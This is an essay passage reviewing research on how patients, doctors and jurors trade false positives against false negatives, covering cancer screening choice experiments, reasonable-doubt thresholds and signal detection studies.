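The figures make it hard to explain a patient's refusal to trade as caring far more about cancer than about colonoscopies. At the maximum, the enhanced scan gives each person an extra one-in-5,000 chance of having a cancer found and an extra 85% chance of a needless colonoscopy. The added risk of a perforated bowel is about one in 590, more than eight times the added chance of finding a cancer.

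Misunderstanding probably explains some refusals. Non-traders were older and less educated, and a third of those who had accepted the maximum changed their answers when reminded of the harms. Mathioudakis, Salakari and colleagues (2019), in *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening*, describe a more obvious case from a survey of 510 British women. In that survey, 15% said they would accept overdiagnosis in the entire population, which suggests that they had not understood what overdiagnosis was.

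Others may refuse to trade false positives against false negatives at all. Gram, Knudsen and colleagues (2023), in *Women's experiences of age-related discontinuation from mammography screening*, interviewed 14 older women in Denmark, where invitations to screening stop at 69. According to figures they cite, continuing to 74 would prevent one breast cancer death per 1,000 women, with 78 more false positives and eight more overdiagnoses. The interviewers explained that the harms of screening grow with age and the benefits shrink. The women did not dispute this, but all concluded that the benefits outweighed the harms, however large the harms were. Four had had false positives themselves, and one had lost part of a breast before doctors established that the lump was benign.

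The women gave mixed reasons. One said she would rather have treatment once too often than once too seldom, which is a real preference about the trade-off. Another thought screening stops people from getting breast cancer, but mammograms find cancers that already exist. Many felt a moral duty to attend and trusted that screening must be good because the authorities offered it. A woman who reasons this way sees no need to consider the number of false positives, because she assumes experts have already weighed it. If the authorities then ask her how many are acceptable, her answer will mostly reflect their own judgement.

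These women are not typical, because Gram and colleagues recruited them for having commented unprompted, on an earlier questionnaire, about the end of their screening invitations. In Canadian interviews reported in *Can you un-ring the bell?*, one woman imagined screening saving her own life, or her daughter's or mother's, and thought the false positives worthwhile. But six women, five of them under 50, thought that preventing one death among women in their forties did not justify the harms.

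Dennison and colleagues give a better idea of how common each attitude is, because they statistically sorted their participants into groups with similar preferences. About two thirds belonged to a group that would probably choose screening even if it prevented no cancers and no deaths. Only about a quarter clearly weighed benefits against harms. The researchers can't say how many of the first group understood the task, because they removed three comprehension questions that seemed to be putting people off. Members of the public who advised on the survey had wanted to leave out the harms.

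### Different people, different benefits or different questions

Differences between people are unlikely to explain the gap between the American and French results, though such differences can be large. When patients and professionals answered the same questions about cancer, the patients' median tipping point was more than three times the professionals', and the French estimates for individual women varied almost twentyfold. But the American and French studies both concerned deaths from breast cancer and false alarms that lead to a biopsy. In the French model, 97.5% of women would accept no more than 127 false positives per death avoided, whereas 63% of the American women said they would accept 500 or more.

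The kind of benefit doesn't explain the pattern either. Avoiding a death is worth more than finding a cancer, because finding a cancer earlier doesn't always prevent a death. People should therefore accept fewer false positives per cancer found than per death avoided. But the colonography participants accepted far more per cancer found than the women in the discrete choice experiments accepted per death avoided. (The colonography paper cites the American figure of 500 per life saved as if it were 500 per cancer found.) The professionals' 1,250 is also far above the English GPs' median of 33 false alarms per cancer, although the GPs could not answer above 100.

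The questions seem to be a more important cause. In the table, the "highest ratio on offer" is the largest number of extra false positives per extra death avoided, or per extra cancer found, that a participant could have faced when choosing between two screening options.

| Experiment | Benefit | Highest ratio on offer | Estimated ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sicsic and colleagues | Death avoided | 30 | 48 (median 27) |
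| Dennison and colleagues | Death avoided | 150 | About 130 and 155 |
| Hall and colleagues | Death avoided | 300 | 205 |
| Colonography | Cancer found | 4,250 | 1,250 (professionals), 4,250 (patients) |

Estimates were higher in experiments that offered higher ratios. In the French experiment, choosing the programme with fewer deaths never meant accepting more than 30 extra false positives per death avoided. In the ovarian experiment, whenever the test with fewer deaths had more false positives, it had at least 50 more per death avoided. A woman willing to accept at most 48 would therefore, other things being equal, always accept the extra false positives in the French experiment and always refuse them in the ovarian one. Researchers could estimate her ratio from either experiment only by extrapolating beyond the ratios it offered.

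Participants may judge whether a number of false positives is large by comparing it with the other numbers they see. This can't fully explain the results, because the highest ratio offered was ten times as large in the ovarian experiment as in the French one, but the estimate was only about four times as large. Researchers also choose ranges to suit the disease, so real differences between the cancers may explain some of the pattern. An experiment could separate these causes by describing the same cancer to everyone and randomly giving half the participants the French range and half the ovarian range.

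A rough calculation suggests which answers are reasonable. Pillay, Guitard and colleagues (2024), in *Patient preferences for breast cancer screening*, reviewed 82 studies and estimated that a false positive lowers quality of life by 0.03 to 0.04, on a scale where 0 is death and 1 is perfect health. Suppose that avoiding a breast cancer death gives a woman 15 more years in perfect health, and that a false positive lowers quality of life by 0.035. The break-even ratio is then about 140 false positives per death avoided if the effects last three years, about 430 if they last one year, and about 5,100 if they last a month. Findings on the duration differ. Mathioudakis and colleagues describe European research that found psychological effects after three years and an American study in which the extra anxiety had gone within a year.

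By this standard, the French estimate of 48 looks low and an answer of 500 is unremarkable. Even 10,000 would be correct for a woman who expects a false alarm to cause about 16 bad days. The calculation omits the cost of the tests and any lasting physical harm, which would both lower the acceptable number. Pillay and colleagues conclude, with low certainty, that most women accept at least a few hundred false positives per death prevented, and they found no evidence on the upper limit.

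### Whether the choices predict behaviour

If discrete choice experiments capture what people care about, they should predict what people do. Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues (2018), in *How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?*, found eight health studies that compared predictions with real decisions, and pooled the results of six. The experiments correctly predicted the choices of 88% of people who took up an option, but only 34% of those who declined it. Suppose that 50 out of 100 people attend screening. At these rates, an experiment would correctly predict that 44 of them would attend, but would also predict that 33 of the other 50 would, putting attendance at 77%.

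Their search ended in August 2015, and *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research* (Zhang, Anh Ho and colleagues, 2025) extended it to July 2024. One of the larger newer studies is *Are Healthcare Choices Predictable*, in which Esther de Bekker-Grob and colleagues ran six experiments on flu vaccination and bowel cancer screening, with 1,200 respondents for each decision. According to *Can Discrete Choice Experiment Technique Predict Real-World Healthcare Decisions?* (2019), a summary from the health economics society ISPOR, the experiments could predict choices as long as the model allowed people to differ in their preferences and in how consistently they chose. Characteristics that helped explain these differences included people's general attitude to the vaccine or test and their past experience of it.

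This is encouraging for forecasting attendance, but it is weak evidence of how people trade off false positives against false negatives. A model can use a woman's liking for screening and her past attendance to predict correctly that she will attend, even if its estimate of how many false positives she would accept is wrong by a factor of ten. To test that estimate, researchers would need to observe people choosing between real programmes with different numbers of false positives, and patients rarely get such a choice.

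Dennison and colleagues came closer to such a test by using the benefits and harms of Britain's existing programmes to predict attendance. They predicted 78% to 87% for bowel screening, compared with actual attendance of 72% in England, and 46% to 58% for cervical screening, compared with 68%. For breast screening, they predicted only 9% to 50%, although 70% of invited women attend. They point out that real decisions also depend on things the experiment left out, such as attitudes to health services, and that many participants were not eligible for the programmes. The predictions may also have been off because the survey gave the harms over a lifetime of screening, whereas public information often gives the chance of a false positive at a single visit.

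## Jurors on false convictions and false acquittals

In a criminal trial, convicting an innocent person is a false positive, and acquitting a guilty person is a false negative. Most doctors and patients consider a missed disease worse than a false alarm, but lawyers have traditionally considered a false conviction worse than a false acquittal. Researchers have spent decades trying to find out whether jurors also consider false convictions worse, and by how much.

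### Ten guilty people and 91%

In the 1760s, the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If he meant that a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, the threshold for conviction is a probability of guilt of 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91%. If he meant the ratio of false acquittals to false convictions that courts should produce, no threshold follows, for the reasons DeKay gives.

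English jurists have proposed ratios other than Blackstone's ten guilty people acquitted for each innocent person convicted. In *The dynamics of reasonable doubt*, Scurich (2012) cites Fortescue, who chose twenty in 1476, Hale, who chose five, and Starkie, who chose ninety-nine in the nineteenth century. These ratios imply that the probability of guilt required to convict is 95%, 83% and 99%, respectively. Scurich also points out that in Blackstone's day a conviction almost always meant a death sentence.

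The 91% figure rests on the assumption that the two correct verdicts are equally good. Suppose a juror scores both at 0, a false acquittal at −1 and a false conviction at −10. The juror should then convict if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or 91%. If the defendant is an alleged terrorist, the juror might score convicting a guilty terrorist at +4 because it prevents further attacks. Acquitting a guilty defendant would then score five points less than convicting him, instead of one, so the threshold would fall to 10/15, or 67%. The juror would still consider a false conviction ten times as bad as a false acquittal. Legal scholars disagree about which correct verdict is better, and Lillquist argues that it depends on the crime.

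Scholars disagree about whether the law should favour defendants as strongly as it does. Epps (2015), in *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice*, argues that Blackstone's principle has no fully persuasive justification today. Allen and Laudan, as summarised by Scurich, calculate that a random American is over 300 times more likely to suffer a serious violent crime than a false conviction. A juror whose values imply a 60% threshold for conviction therefore departs from legal tradition, but has not made a demonstrable mistake.

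### Forced to choose, or free not to

Before an assault trial in Texas, a defence lawyer asked 61 prospective jurors whether they agreed with Blackstone's ratio. Five agreed, 49 disagreed and seven were undecided. The appeals court noted that these answers revealed little, because a person who disagreed might think the ratio too high or too low, or might reject the idea that any error is acceptable. Garrett and Mitchell (2023) open *Error Aversions and Due Process* with this case, then report their own surveys, in which over 12,000 Americans answered a simpler question.

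Until then, the main evidence had come from the General Social Survey, a series of face-to-face interviews with American adults. In five of the years between 1985 and 2016, interviewers asked which mistake is worse, a false conviction or a false acquittal. Of those who chose, 74% said convicting an innocent person is worse. But the interviewers did not offer "equally bad" as an answer, and many people said they couldn't choose or gave no answer.

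In an earlier study of fingerprint evidence, Garrett and Mitchell asked people to rate the seriousness of a false conviction and a false acquittal separately on a six-point scale. The average ratings were 5.78 and 5.10, respectively, and 48% of the 689 participants rated both errors the same. The most common rating for each error was the maximum, so some of these people may have considered one error worse but been unable to rate it any higher.

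In the later surveys, respondents could say which error "causes more harm to society" or that the two are equally bad. One version had five options, so respondents could also say whether one error was "much" or "somewhat" more harmful.

| Question | False conviction worse | Equally bad | False acquittal worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey, forced choice | 74% | Not offered | 26% |
| Three options | 25% | 61% | 14% |
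| Five options | 20% | 63% | 17% |

Garrett and Mitchell conclude that forced-choice questions misled earlier researchers and that most Americans reject Blackstone's principle. Most Democrats, most Republicans and most independents said that false convictions and false acquittals are equally bad. Most people also said this when they imagined serving on juries in cases ranging from first-degree murder to drunk driving.

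The two sets of results are compatible only if most people who call the errors equally bad would choose the same one if forced to pick. To raise the 25% to 74%, about 80% of them would have to choose false conviction. This is possible but seems unlikely, because people with a slight preference could have chosen "somewhat more harmful" in the five-option version, and 63% still called the errors equally bad. One of the five options, as printed in the article, refers to "failing to convict an innocent person", which is not an error. If respondents saw this wording, the 9% who chose it are hard to interpret. The questions also differ in more than the number of options, so it would help to ask the same question in both formats, with people randomly assigned to one.

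"More harm to society" could mean the harm of one error or the total harm of all such errors. The difference matters to anyone using the answers to estimate how much worse one error is than the other. Someone might consider a false conviction five times as bad as a false acquittal, but believe that courts make five false acquittals for every false conviction. That person could sensibly answer "equally bad" because the total harms would be equal, even though their threshold for convicting should be 83%. The concern is realistic, because in one of the surveys, people on all sides of the question believed that false acquittals were more common.

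### Taxes, points and a hundred mistakes

To measure how much worse people consider one error than the other, Garrett and Mitchell asked people how much extra tax they would pay each year to reduce each kind. On average, people would pay $69.49 more to reduce false convictions than to reduce false acquittals. Most would pay either the same amount for both or nothing for either, and Garrett and Mitchell take this as further evidence that most people care equally about the two errors. But people who refuse to pay any extra tax reveal nothing about how they compare the errors. Garrett and Mitchell also did not tell people how many errors the money would prevent, so those who offered more to reduce false convictions may have thought the money would prevent more false convictions than false acquittals.

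People answering another question had to assume that juries make 100 wrong decisions a year and say how they would divide these between false convictions and false acquittals. The average answer was 39 false convictions and 61 false acquittals, while the median and the most common answer were both 50:50.

People answer this question with an error ratio, which reveals little about how harmful they consider each error. Because the total is fixed at 100, removing one false conviction always adds one false acquittal. Anyone who considers a false conviction even slightly worse than a false acquittal should therefore choose no false convictions and 100 false acquittals. That holds whether they consider it twice as bad or 100 times as bad, if that comparison stays the same however many errors there are. Anyone who considers the errors equally bad should find every division equally good. Neither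 view makes 30 false convictions and 70 false acquittals the single best answer, so people who gave answers like this must have considered something else. They may have wanted to share the errors fairly between defendants and victims, or felt that each additional false acquittal does more harm than the one before.

According to ELS Blog's *Experimental Evidence of Type I and Type II Error Tradeoffs* (2025), Stanton Hudja and colleagues gave students and members of the public a fixed number of points to use on reducing the chance of false convictions or false acquittals, without forcing them to choose between the two. Most gave priority to reducing false convictions, although the researchers had not mentioned reasonable doubt. Participants also considered how effective the points were, which makes their choices harder to convert into a cost ratio, because a person may put points where they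 reduce errors most rather than where the harm is worst.

Even people's view of which error is worse can depend on whether they are asked about policy or about themselves. *Better to Let a Guilty Man Go Free?* (American Judges Association, 2015) describes a study by Scurich of over 500 American adults. Most said that false convictions are worse as a matter of policy, but they differed widely on how much worse. When Scurich asked which error's consequences they would rather suffer themselves, over a quarter effectively reversed their preference.

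Rude and Shaddy (2024), in *People Endorse Harsher Policies in Principle Than in Practice*, found that people are more eager to correct wrongful punishments than to prevent them. As a result, they support harsher policies before any mistakes have happened than afterwards.

### Three thresholds for the same juror

Researchers who study jurors often ask about the threshold instead of the errors. The law requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and a juror who can say what probability of guilt this means has stated a threshold. Dhami (2008), in *On measuring quantitative interpretations of reasonable doubt*, compared three ways of measuring it:

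- In direct rating, people give the percentage of certainty that they would require to convict.
- In the method based on decision theory, people rate how good or bad the possible verdicts are, and the researcher calculates the threshold from these values.
- In the membership function method, people see a series of percentages and mark how well each one fits the phrase "reasonable doubt". The best-fitting percentage is the peak, and the range of percentages that fit at least partly is the spread.

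The three methods gave significantly different thresholds, and a person's threshold by one method was uncorrelated with their threshold by another. Yet all three predicted verdicts equally well.

Three measures that are uncorrelated with one another can still predict the same outcome equally well, though only moderately well. Each can have a correlation of up to about 0.57 with the outcome, because the squares of the three correlations can't add up to more than 1. Dhami suggests that the methods capture different aspects of reasonable doubt. For example, one might reflect a juror's understanding of the phrase, and another the juror's dislike of convicting innocent people. Both could affect the verdict without being related to each other.

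A verdict also depends on how likely the juror thinks it is that the defendant is guilty, and when that estimate is far from the juror's threshold, the exact threshold hardly matters. In one of Garrett and Mitchell's mock trials, people who voted to acquit typically put the likelihood of guilt below 50%, and people who voted to convict typically put it above 75%. Thresholds of 55%, 65% and 75% all predict that a juror who says 40% will acquit and that one who says 85% will convict. A researcher could shuffle these thresholds among the jurors at random and still predict most verdicts.

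An older experiment supports this explanation. For *In Search of Reasonable Doubt*, Dane (1985) had 168 students read a trial transcript and decide the case in juries of four. He used four methods of estimating thresholds to reconstruct their decisions, and all four did better than chance. One of the two most accurate methods assumed that everyone who saw the same evidence had the same threshold. If a single threshold for everyone works as well as individual ones, accurate predictions are poor evidence that a method has measured each juror's own trade-off.

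### Stated certainty and the value of four outcomes

Connolly (1987), in *Decision Theory, Reasonable Doubt, and the Utility of Erroneous Acquittals*, also found that the threshold depends on the method. The level of certainty people said they would need to convict differed significantly from the level implied by the values they gave the four possible outcomes. He argues that this happens because people are unclear about whether acquitting a guilty person or convicting an innocent one is more serious, not because the methods are at fault.

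Suppose a juror scores the outcomes of a trial from 0 to 100, giving both correct verdicts 100 and a false conviction 0. These scores imply a threshold of 95% only if the juror gives a false acquittal about 95, which makes freeing a guilty person almost as good as convicting him. Few people would score the acquittal of a murderer that high. If the juror gives a false acquittal 20, the threshold is only 56%.

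This gap may reflect confusion, as Connolly says, or it could arise because people use different knowledge to answer the two questions. Most people have heard that a criminal conviction requires near certainty and can repeat a figure like 95% without having compared the harms. To score the outcomes, they have to make that comparison themselves, on a scale that discourages them from rating a serious error at 95 out of 100.

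### How much proof, or how much doubt

The wording of the judge's instructions can also change the reported threshold. *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt* (Dhami, Lundrigan and Mueller-Johnson, 2015) found this effect when it tested two definitions from American courts. One describes proof that would make a reasonable person willing to act in the most important affairs of life, and the other describes doubt that would make such a person hesitate to act. The 200 participants were eligible for jury service and worked at a large pharmaceutical company in Britain. Each read one of the definitions or one of two artificial mixtures of them.

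| Method | Proof that makes a person willing to act | Doubt that makes a person hesitate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | 89.1% | 39.9% |
| Membership function, peak | 94.6% | 79.1% |

Dhami and colleagues conclude that the definition based on doubt, which courts have generally preferred, lowers the standard of proof and would lead to more false convictions. That conclusion is probably wrong for the direct ratings. People who read that definition said how much doubt would make them hesitate to find someone guilty. A very cautious juror might answer 10%, meaning that they would need to be more than 90% certain, but the researchers would treat 10% as the certainty required. If the average answer of 39.9% refers to doubt, the threshold is about 60% certainty. Answers had a standard deviation of 28 points, compared with 8 for the other definition, which is what we would expect if some people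 answered in terms of doubt and others in terms of certainty.

Unlike in the 2008 experiment, the two methods agreed to some extent, with a correlation of 0.50. Part of the correlation comes from combining the two groups, because people who read the definition based on doubt gave lower answers by both methods. Given the groups' averages and standard deviations, the correlation would be about 0.29 even if the methods were uncorrelated within each group.

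Dhami and colleagues say the results also differ because direct rating asks for the lowest percentage that meets the standard, while the peak is the percentage that fits it best. For the definition based on proof, the two figures are 89.1% and 94.6%. This small difference matters because the first figure implies that a false conviction is about eight times as bad as a false acquittal, and the second implies almost eighteen times.

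People seem better at applying a threshold they are given than at producing one. Scurich describes an experiment by Kagehiro and Stanton in which mock jurors who read verbal definitions were as likely to convict under reasonable doubt as under the much weaker standard used in civil cases. When the definitions contained numbers, reasonable doubt led to significantly fewer convictions. Courts in the United States and in England and Wales have firmly resisted giving jurors numbers. English judges tell jurors that they must be "sure", and Zander (2026), in *Reasonable doubt?*, calls for an expert committee to consider whether jurors need more help understanding what this means.

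### From aversions to verdicts

People's answers about the size of the trade-off are unstable, but their answers about which error is worse are associated with their verdicts. Garrett and Mitchell compared these answers with people's votes in several mock trials. In one, 58% of those who considered false acquittals worse voted to convict, compared with 25% of those who considered false convictions worse. Across the studies, people who considered the errors equally bad consistently fell between the other two groups. Garrett and Mitchell randomly assigned people to versions of each trial and checked that no version had too many people from one group. None of the mock jurors discussed the case with others before voting, so the results may not apply to real juries.

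The evidence from outside the courtroom is more mixed. Givati (2019), in *Preferences for Criminal Justice Error Types*, reports a strong correlation across countries between people's preferences between the two errors and the share of the population in prison. Garrett and Mitchell report that Americans who worry more about false acquittals are willing to spend more on policing, but in Australia, support for more police funding came from people who worry more about false convictions.

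So the direction of a person's answer is somewhat informative, even though its size is not. It is mainly useful for comparing jurors with one another, rather than for locating their thresholds. People who think a false acquittal is worse should convict at less than 50% certainty. In one of Garrett and Mitchell's studies, people with this view needed to think guilt was 71% likely, on average, before they convicted, which implies that a false conviction is about 2.4 times as bad. Those who considered false convictions worse waited until 81%, which implies 4.3 times. The two groups differed in the expected direction, but the first group's threshold contradicts its stated view, possibly because jurors try to follow the law even when they don't share the values behind it.

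### Different costs or different beliefs

The difference in verdicts might come entirely from beliefs about facts rather than from thresholds. People who are more averse to false acquittals also rate the prosecution's case as stronger, trust forensic evidence more, and believe that a larger share of defendants are guilty. These beliefs can change a verdict even when jurors weigh the two errors the same way.

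Suppose two jurors both require 85% certainty to convict and hear evidence that is nine times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if he is innocent. Before hearing it, the first juror thinks the chance of guilt is 50%, and the second thinks it is 30%. The evidence multiplies the odds of guilt by nine, which brings the first juror to 90% and the second to 79%. The first convicts and the second acquits, although both consider a false conviction worse than a false acquittal by the same ratio.

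Garrett and Mitchell found evidence for both explanations. In the study with thresholds of 71% and 81%, people with different aversions differed both in how much certainty they required and in how strong they considered the evidence. In another study, all groups required about 80% certainty on average, but those who worried more about false acquittals considered the prosecution's case much stronger. Garrett and Mitchell suspect that both effects occur at times.

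The size of the gap in conviction rates suggests that jurors' beliefs about guilt matter more than their thresholds for convicting. If jurors' estimates of the probability of guilt were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, lowering the threshold from 81% to 71% would raise the conviction rate by only 10 percentage points, but the gap between 25% and 58% is 33 points. For thresholds to explain the whole gap, a third of jurors would need estimates between 71% and 81%. This comparison is rough, because the figures come from different studies and real estimates of guilt are not spread evenly.

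A British study also found that differences in how people interpret reasonable doubt explain only part of the link between their attitudes to trials and their verdicts. In *Predicting verdicts using pre-trial attitudes and standard of proof*, Lundrigan, Dhami and Mueller-Johnson (2013) asked 113 people eligible for jury service about their attitudes to trials, their interpretation of reasonable doubt and their verdict in a hypothetical burglary case.

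Jurors' thresholds for conviction may not be separate from their beliefs about guilt. In three studies of mock jurors, Scurich tracked estimates of guilt and implicit thresholds as the evidence came in. The threshold fell when evidence made guilt seem more likely and rose when evidence made it seem less likely. He argues that jurors do this to avoid close decisions. In decision theory, a threshold depends only on the values of the outcomes, so new evidence should not change it.

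Random error in jurors' answers could produce some of the same pattern. Suppose jurors always convict when their actual belief in guilt reaches 80%, but report that belief with random error. When the case is weak, many of the high estimates are high by chance, so some jurors will report 85% and still acquit. When the case is strong, fewer of the high estimates are high by chance, so the threshold will appear lower even though it is still 80%.

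Garrett, Mitchell and colleagues have since tried to change the verdicts by appealing to jurors' values. In an experiment described in the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Beyond Protecting the Innocent*, a nationally representative sample of Americans read about a burglary trial. In some versions, the defence lawyer reminded the jury of Blackstone's principle. The reminder did not weaken the link between people's aversions and their willingness to convict. This would be expected if aversions work mainly through beliefs about the evidence, though jurors may also have dismissed the reminder as a lawyer's tactic. Aversions also affected whether people would, as eyewitnesses, identify a suspect, but had little to do with whether they would call the police about a stranger trying a door at night.

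In a cleaner test, researchers would tell people how likely the defendant is to be guilty instead of leaving them to judge the evidence. They could say that 80 of every 100 defendants with exactly this evidence against them are guilty, vary that number from person to person, and ask each person for a verdict. If people who were given the same figure and believed it still voted differently depending on which error they considered worse, beliefs about the strength of the evidence could not explain the difference.

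## What decisions reveal about costs

When people can't state a trade-off reliably, their decisions may help reveal it, but those decisions also depend on how they judge the evidence. A doctor who can't say how much worse a miss is than a false alarm still treats some patients and not others, and her choices have consequences that answers to a questionnaire lack. Mock jurors' verdicts, however, depended on how strong they thought the evidence was as well as on which error they considered worse, so the verdicts alone don't show how they weighed the errors. The same problem applies to doctors, judges and anyone else who decides under uncertainty.

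### One decision, two unknowns

Suppose a doctor believes every risk is twice as high as it is. Her cost ratio is 4:1, so she treats anyone whose risk she believes is at least 20%. An observer with accurate data sees her start treating at a true risk of 10% and infers a cost ratio of 9:1. A colleague who judges risks correctly and has a ratio of 9:1 would treat exactly the same patients, so the observer could not tell the two doctors apart from their treatment decisions, no matter how many he saw.

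If someone multiplies every risk by $k$ and has a cost ratio of $R$, the observer will infer a ratio of

$$R_{\text{inferred}} = k(1+R) - 1.$$

A doctor with the same 4:1 ratio who estimates every risk at half its true value would start treating at a true risk of 40%, and would appear to have a ratio of 1.5:1. Misjudging risks by up to a factor of two can therefore make a 4:1 ratio look like anything from 1.5:1 to 9:1.

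The observer could correct for this by asking the doctor how high she thinks each patient's risk is. She would say 20% for a patient whose risk is 10%, and the observer could then work out her real ratio. This works only if she reports only her belief, and Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) suggest in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* that doctors may not. They reanalysed a survey by Morgan and colleagues in which 553 practitioners greatly overestimated the probability of several diseases. They argue that the practitioners may have reported something closer to their inclination to act, which already includes their fear of missing a case.

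In their model, the odds a doctor reports are the true odds multiplied by her cost ratio. If $p$ is the true probability and $q$ the reported one, then

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = R\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Suppose a doctor with a cost ratio of 9:1 sees a patient with a 10% risk. The true odds are 1 to 9, so she reports even odds, or 50%. An analyst who takes this figure as her belief will conclude that she starts treating at 50% and considers the two errors equally bad. The analyst would conclude this whatever her ratio was, because in this model the reported probability at the treatment threshold is always 50%. The tuberculosis professionals in South Africa and Lesotho may have inflated their probabilities in a similar way, since theirs were far higher than the experts'.

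Nixon and colleagues work backwards from the overestimates to calculate cost ratios of 15.8:1 for pneumonia, 16.7:1 for breast cancer and 21.4:1 for coronary artery disease. They consider these realistic, partly because an older study of doctors' attitudes to pneumonia implies a similar ratio of 14.7:1. But the calculation assumes that the doctors' private beliefs were exactly right, so it attributes every overestimate entirely to the cost ratio. A doctor who simply thought that pneumonia was far more common than it is would produce the same 15.8:1. Nixon and colleagues suggest that costs explain the overestimates, but they did not test this hypothesis. Researchers could test it by paying doctors for accurate probabilities, which would give them a reason to leave their fear of a miss out of their answers.

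### When the experimenter sets the costs

In a laboratory, researchers can remove one of the two unknowns by deciding what each error costs. Participants sort ambiguous images or sounds into two categories, A and B, and earn money or points according to the outcome. Signal detection theory, which also separated the GPs' skill from their willingness to refer, then gives the best cut-off. As *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* sets out, its distance from the neutral position is

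$$c_{\text{opt}} = \frac{\ln \beta}{d'},$$

where $d'$ is the participant's ability to tell A from B. To get $\beta$, one divides the frequency of A by the frequency of B and multiplies by the cost of getting an A wrong relative to the cost of getting a B wrong. People who can tell A from B easily need only a small shift, because they seldom face a doubtful case.

Studies usually find that people shift their cut-off in the right direction but not far enough. In *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) showed 319 people two squares of white dots for 0.3 seconds, one with 100 dots and the other with 85, and asked which had more. On some trials, a correct answer earned three points on one side and one point on the other, while a wrong answer earned nothing. Participants should therefore have chosen the less valuable side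 only when they were at least 75% sure it was correct. On other trials, every correct answer earned one point, but participants read that one side was three times as likely to be right, which calls for the same shift.

The table gives the median cut-offs for trials favouring each side, ignoring their signs. The last column converts them into the ratio an observer would infer from the choices alone. The conversion works because a participant who shifts a fraction $f$ of the best distance behaves as if the ratio were $3^f$ instead of 3. It is rough because it uses medians.

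| What favoured one side | Actual cut-offs | Best cut-offs | Inferred ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points, shown before the dots | 0.19 and 0.23 | 0.69 and 0.67 | 1.4:1 and 1.5:1 |
| Points, shown after the dots | 0.30 and 0.23 | 0.73 and 0.74 | 1.6:1 and 1.4:1 |
| Likelihood, shown before the dots | 0.58 and 0.55 | 0.76 and 0.79 | 2.3:1 and 2.1:1 |
| Likelihood, shown after the dots | 0.75 and 0.67 | 0.95 and 0.91 | 2.4:1 and 2.2:1 |

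With points at stake, participants shifted their decisions only about a third as far as the payoffs warranted. An observer who didn't know the payoffs would infer from those decisions that one error was about 1.5 times as costly as the other, when it was three times as costly.

Perhaps the participants also liked being right. If a correct answer was worth three extra points to them in satisfaction, the two sides were really worth six and four, and 1.5:1 was the correct ratio. This would explain why they shifted further when one side was more likely, since favouring the likelier side also produces more correct answers. They still fell short of the best cut-off for the odds they had read, possibly because they overestimated how well they could see the difference. Someone who thinks her $d'$ is twice what it is will shift half as far. So even when the experimenter sets the costs, the participants'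 beliefs and private values remain unknown. (The likelihood cues were in fact right on only 66% of trials, or about 2:1. Against those odds the shift was slightly too large, but participants got no feedback from which to learn this.)

Feedback and financial penalties don't necessarily lead people to avoid the more serious mistake. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* describes three experiments in which participants had little or no useful memory of the items they were judging and one kind of mistake was critical, so the sensible strategy was to rely heavily on the safe answer. In the first experiment, the average rate of critical errors never fell below 25%, even though participants were reprimanded after each one. A personal financial penalty in the second experiment led to similar results. The third experiment had no study phase, so participants had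 nothing to remember, but most still relied partly on impressions they knew were uninformative.

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) found that participants who were poor at classifying items relied too little on an automatic system that was much better at it. People seem reluctant to give up their own judgment of a case, even when that judgment is weak and the payoffs clearly favor the other choice.

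If doctors behaved like the participants in the dots experiment, those who considered one error 10 times as bad as the other would make decisions that implied a ratio of roughly 2:1. That is a large extrapolation from a game with tiny stakes, but it gives a reason to suspect that decisions understate how unequal people consider the two errors.

### Doctors who were told the threshold

Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) found the opposite tendency among doctors in *How do physicians decide to treat*. They gave six vignettes to 41 people, 39 of them practising doctors. Three vignettes concerned a possible pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), and three a possible relapse of acute myeloid leukaemia. The probability of an embolism was always 50%. The researchers gave the benefits and harms of treatment and varied them to raise or lower the calculated threshold, which is the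 probability above which a doctor should treat. The first vignette for each disease also included this threshold.

| Calculated threshold | Treated the possible embolism | Treated the possible relapse |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 100% | 88% |
| Middle | 98% | 66% |
| High | 39% | 20% |

Djulbegovic and colleagues conclude that doctors act according to a threshold, because fewer treated as the threshold rose. However, even the "high" thresholds were below the probability of disease, so treatment was the better choice under the formula in all six vignettes. Even so, 25 of the 41 respondents withheld treatment from an embolism patient when it became less attractive. These doctors responded too much to a change in costs, unlike the participants in the dots experiment, who responded too little.

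The doctors' own values may explain why. They also rated how much they would regret failing to treat a sick patient and treating a healthy one. For the embolism vignette with the high threshold, the median ratio of these ratings was 0.98, which implies a threshold of 50.5%, almost exactly the patient's risk. Thresholds based on the doctors' ratings matched 76% of decisions in that vignette, while the formula matched 39%. Across all six vignettes, the ratings matched 76% and the formula 68%. A model that combined the two matched the most, at 85%.

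So these doctors' decisions agreed better with their statements than with the formula. Arithmetic mistakes are an unlikely explanation, because the researchers had done the arithmetic for them. The doctors may instead have given the harms of treatment more weight than the published figures did. But they gave their ratings and made their decisions in the same survey, so some may have adjusted one to fit the other. With only 41 respondents, the ratings' overall advantage over the formula was also borderline.

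### Radiologists who flag more and miss more

To infer costs from decisions in real practice, researchers have to separate costs from skill as well as from beliefs. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments run by the US Veterans Health Administration. Which radiologist reads an X-ray depends largely on who is available, so radiologists in the same place see a similar mix of patients. The researchers counted a miss when a patient left without a pneumonia diagnosis but returned and received one within ten days. They couldn't count false positives directly, because antibiotics often make it impossible to tell afterward whether a patient had pneumonia.

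A radiologist at the 10th percentile diagnosed pneumonia in 8.9% of patients, and one at the 90th percentile did so in 12.3%. Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases. If radiologists had been equally skilled and differed only in how much they feared a miss, those who diagnosed more would have missed fewer. An observer who used diagnosis rates alone to infer how much radiologists feared a miss would therefore have attributed to caution what was due to lower skill.

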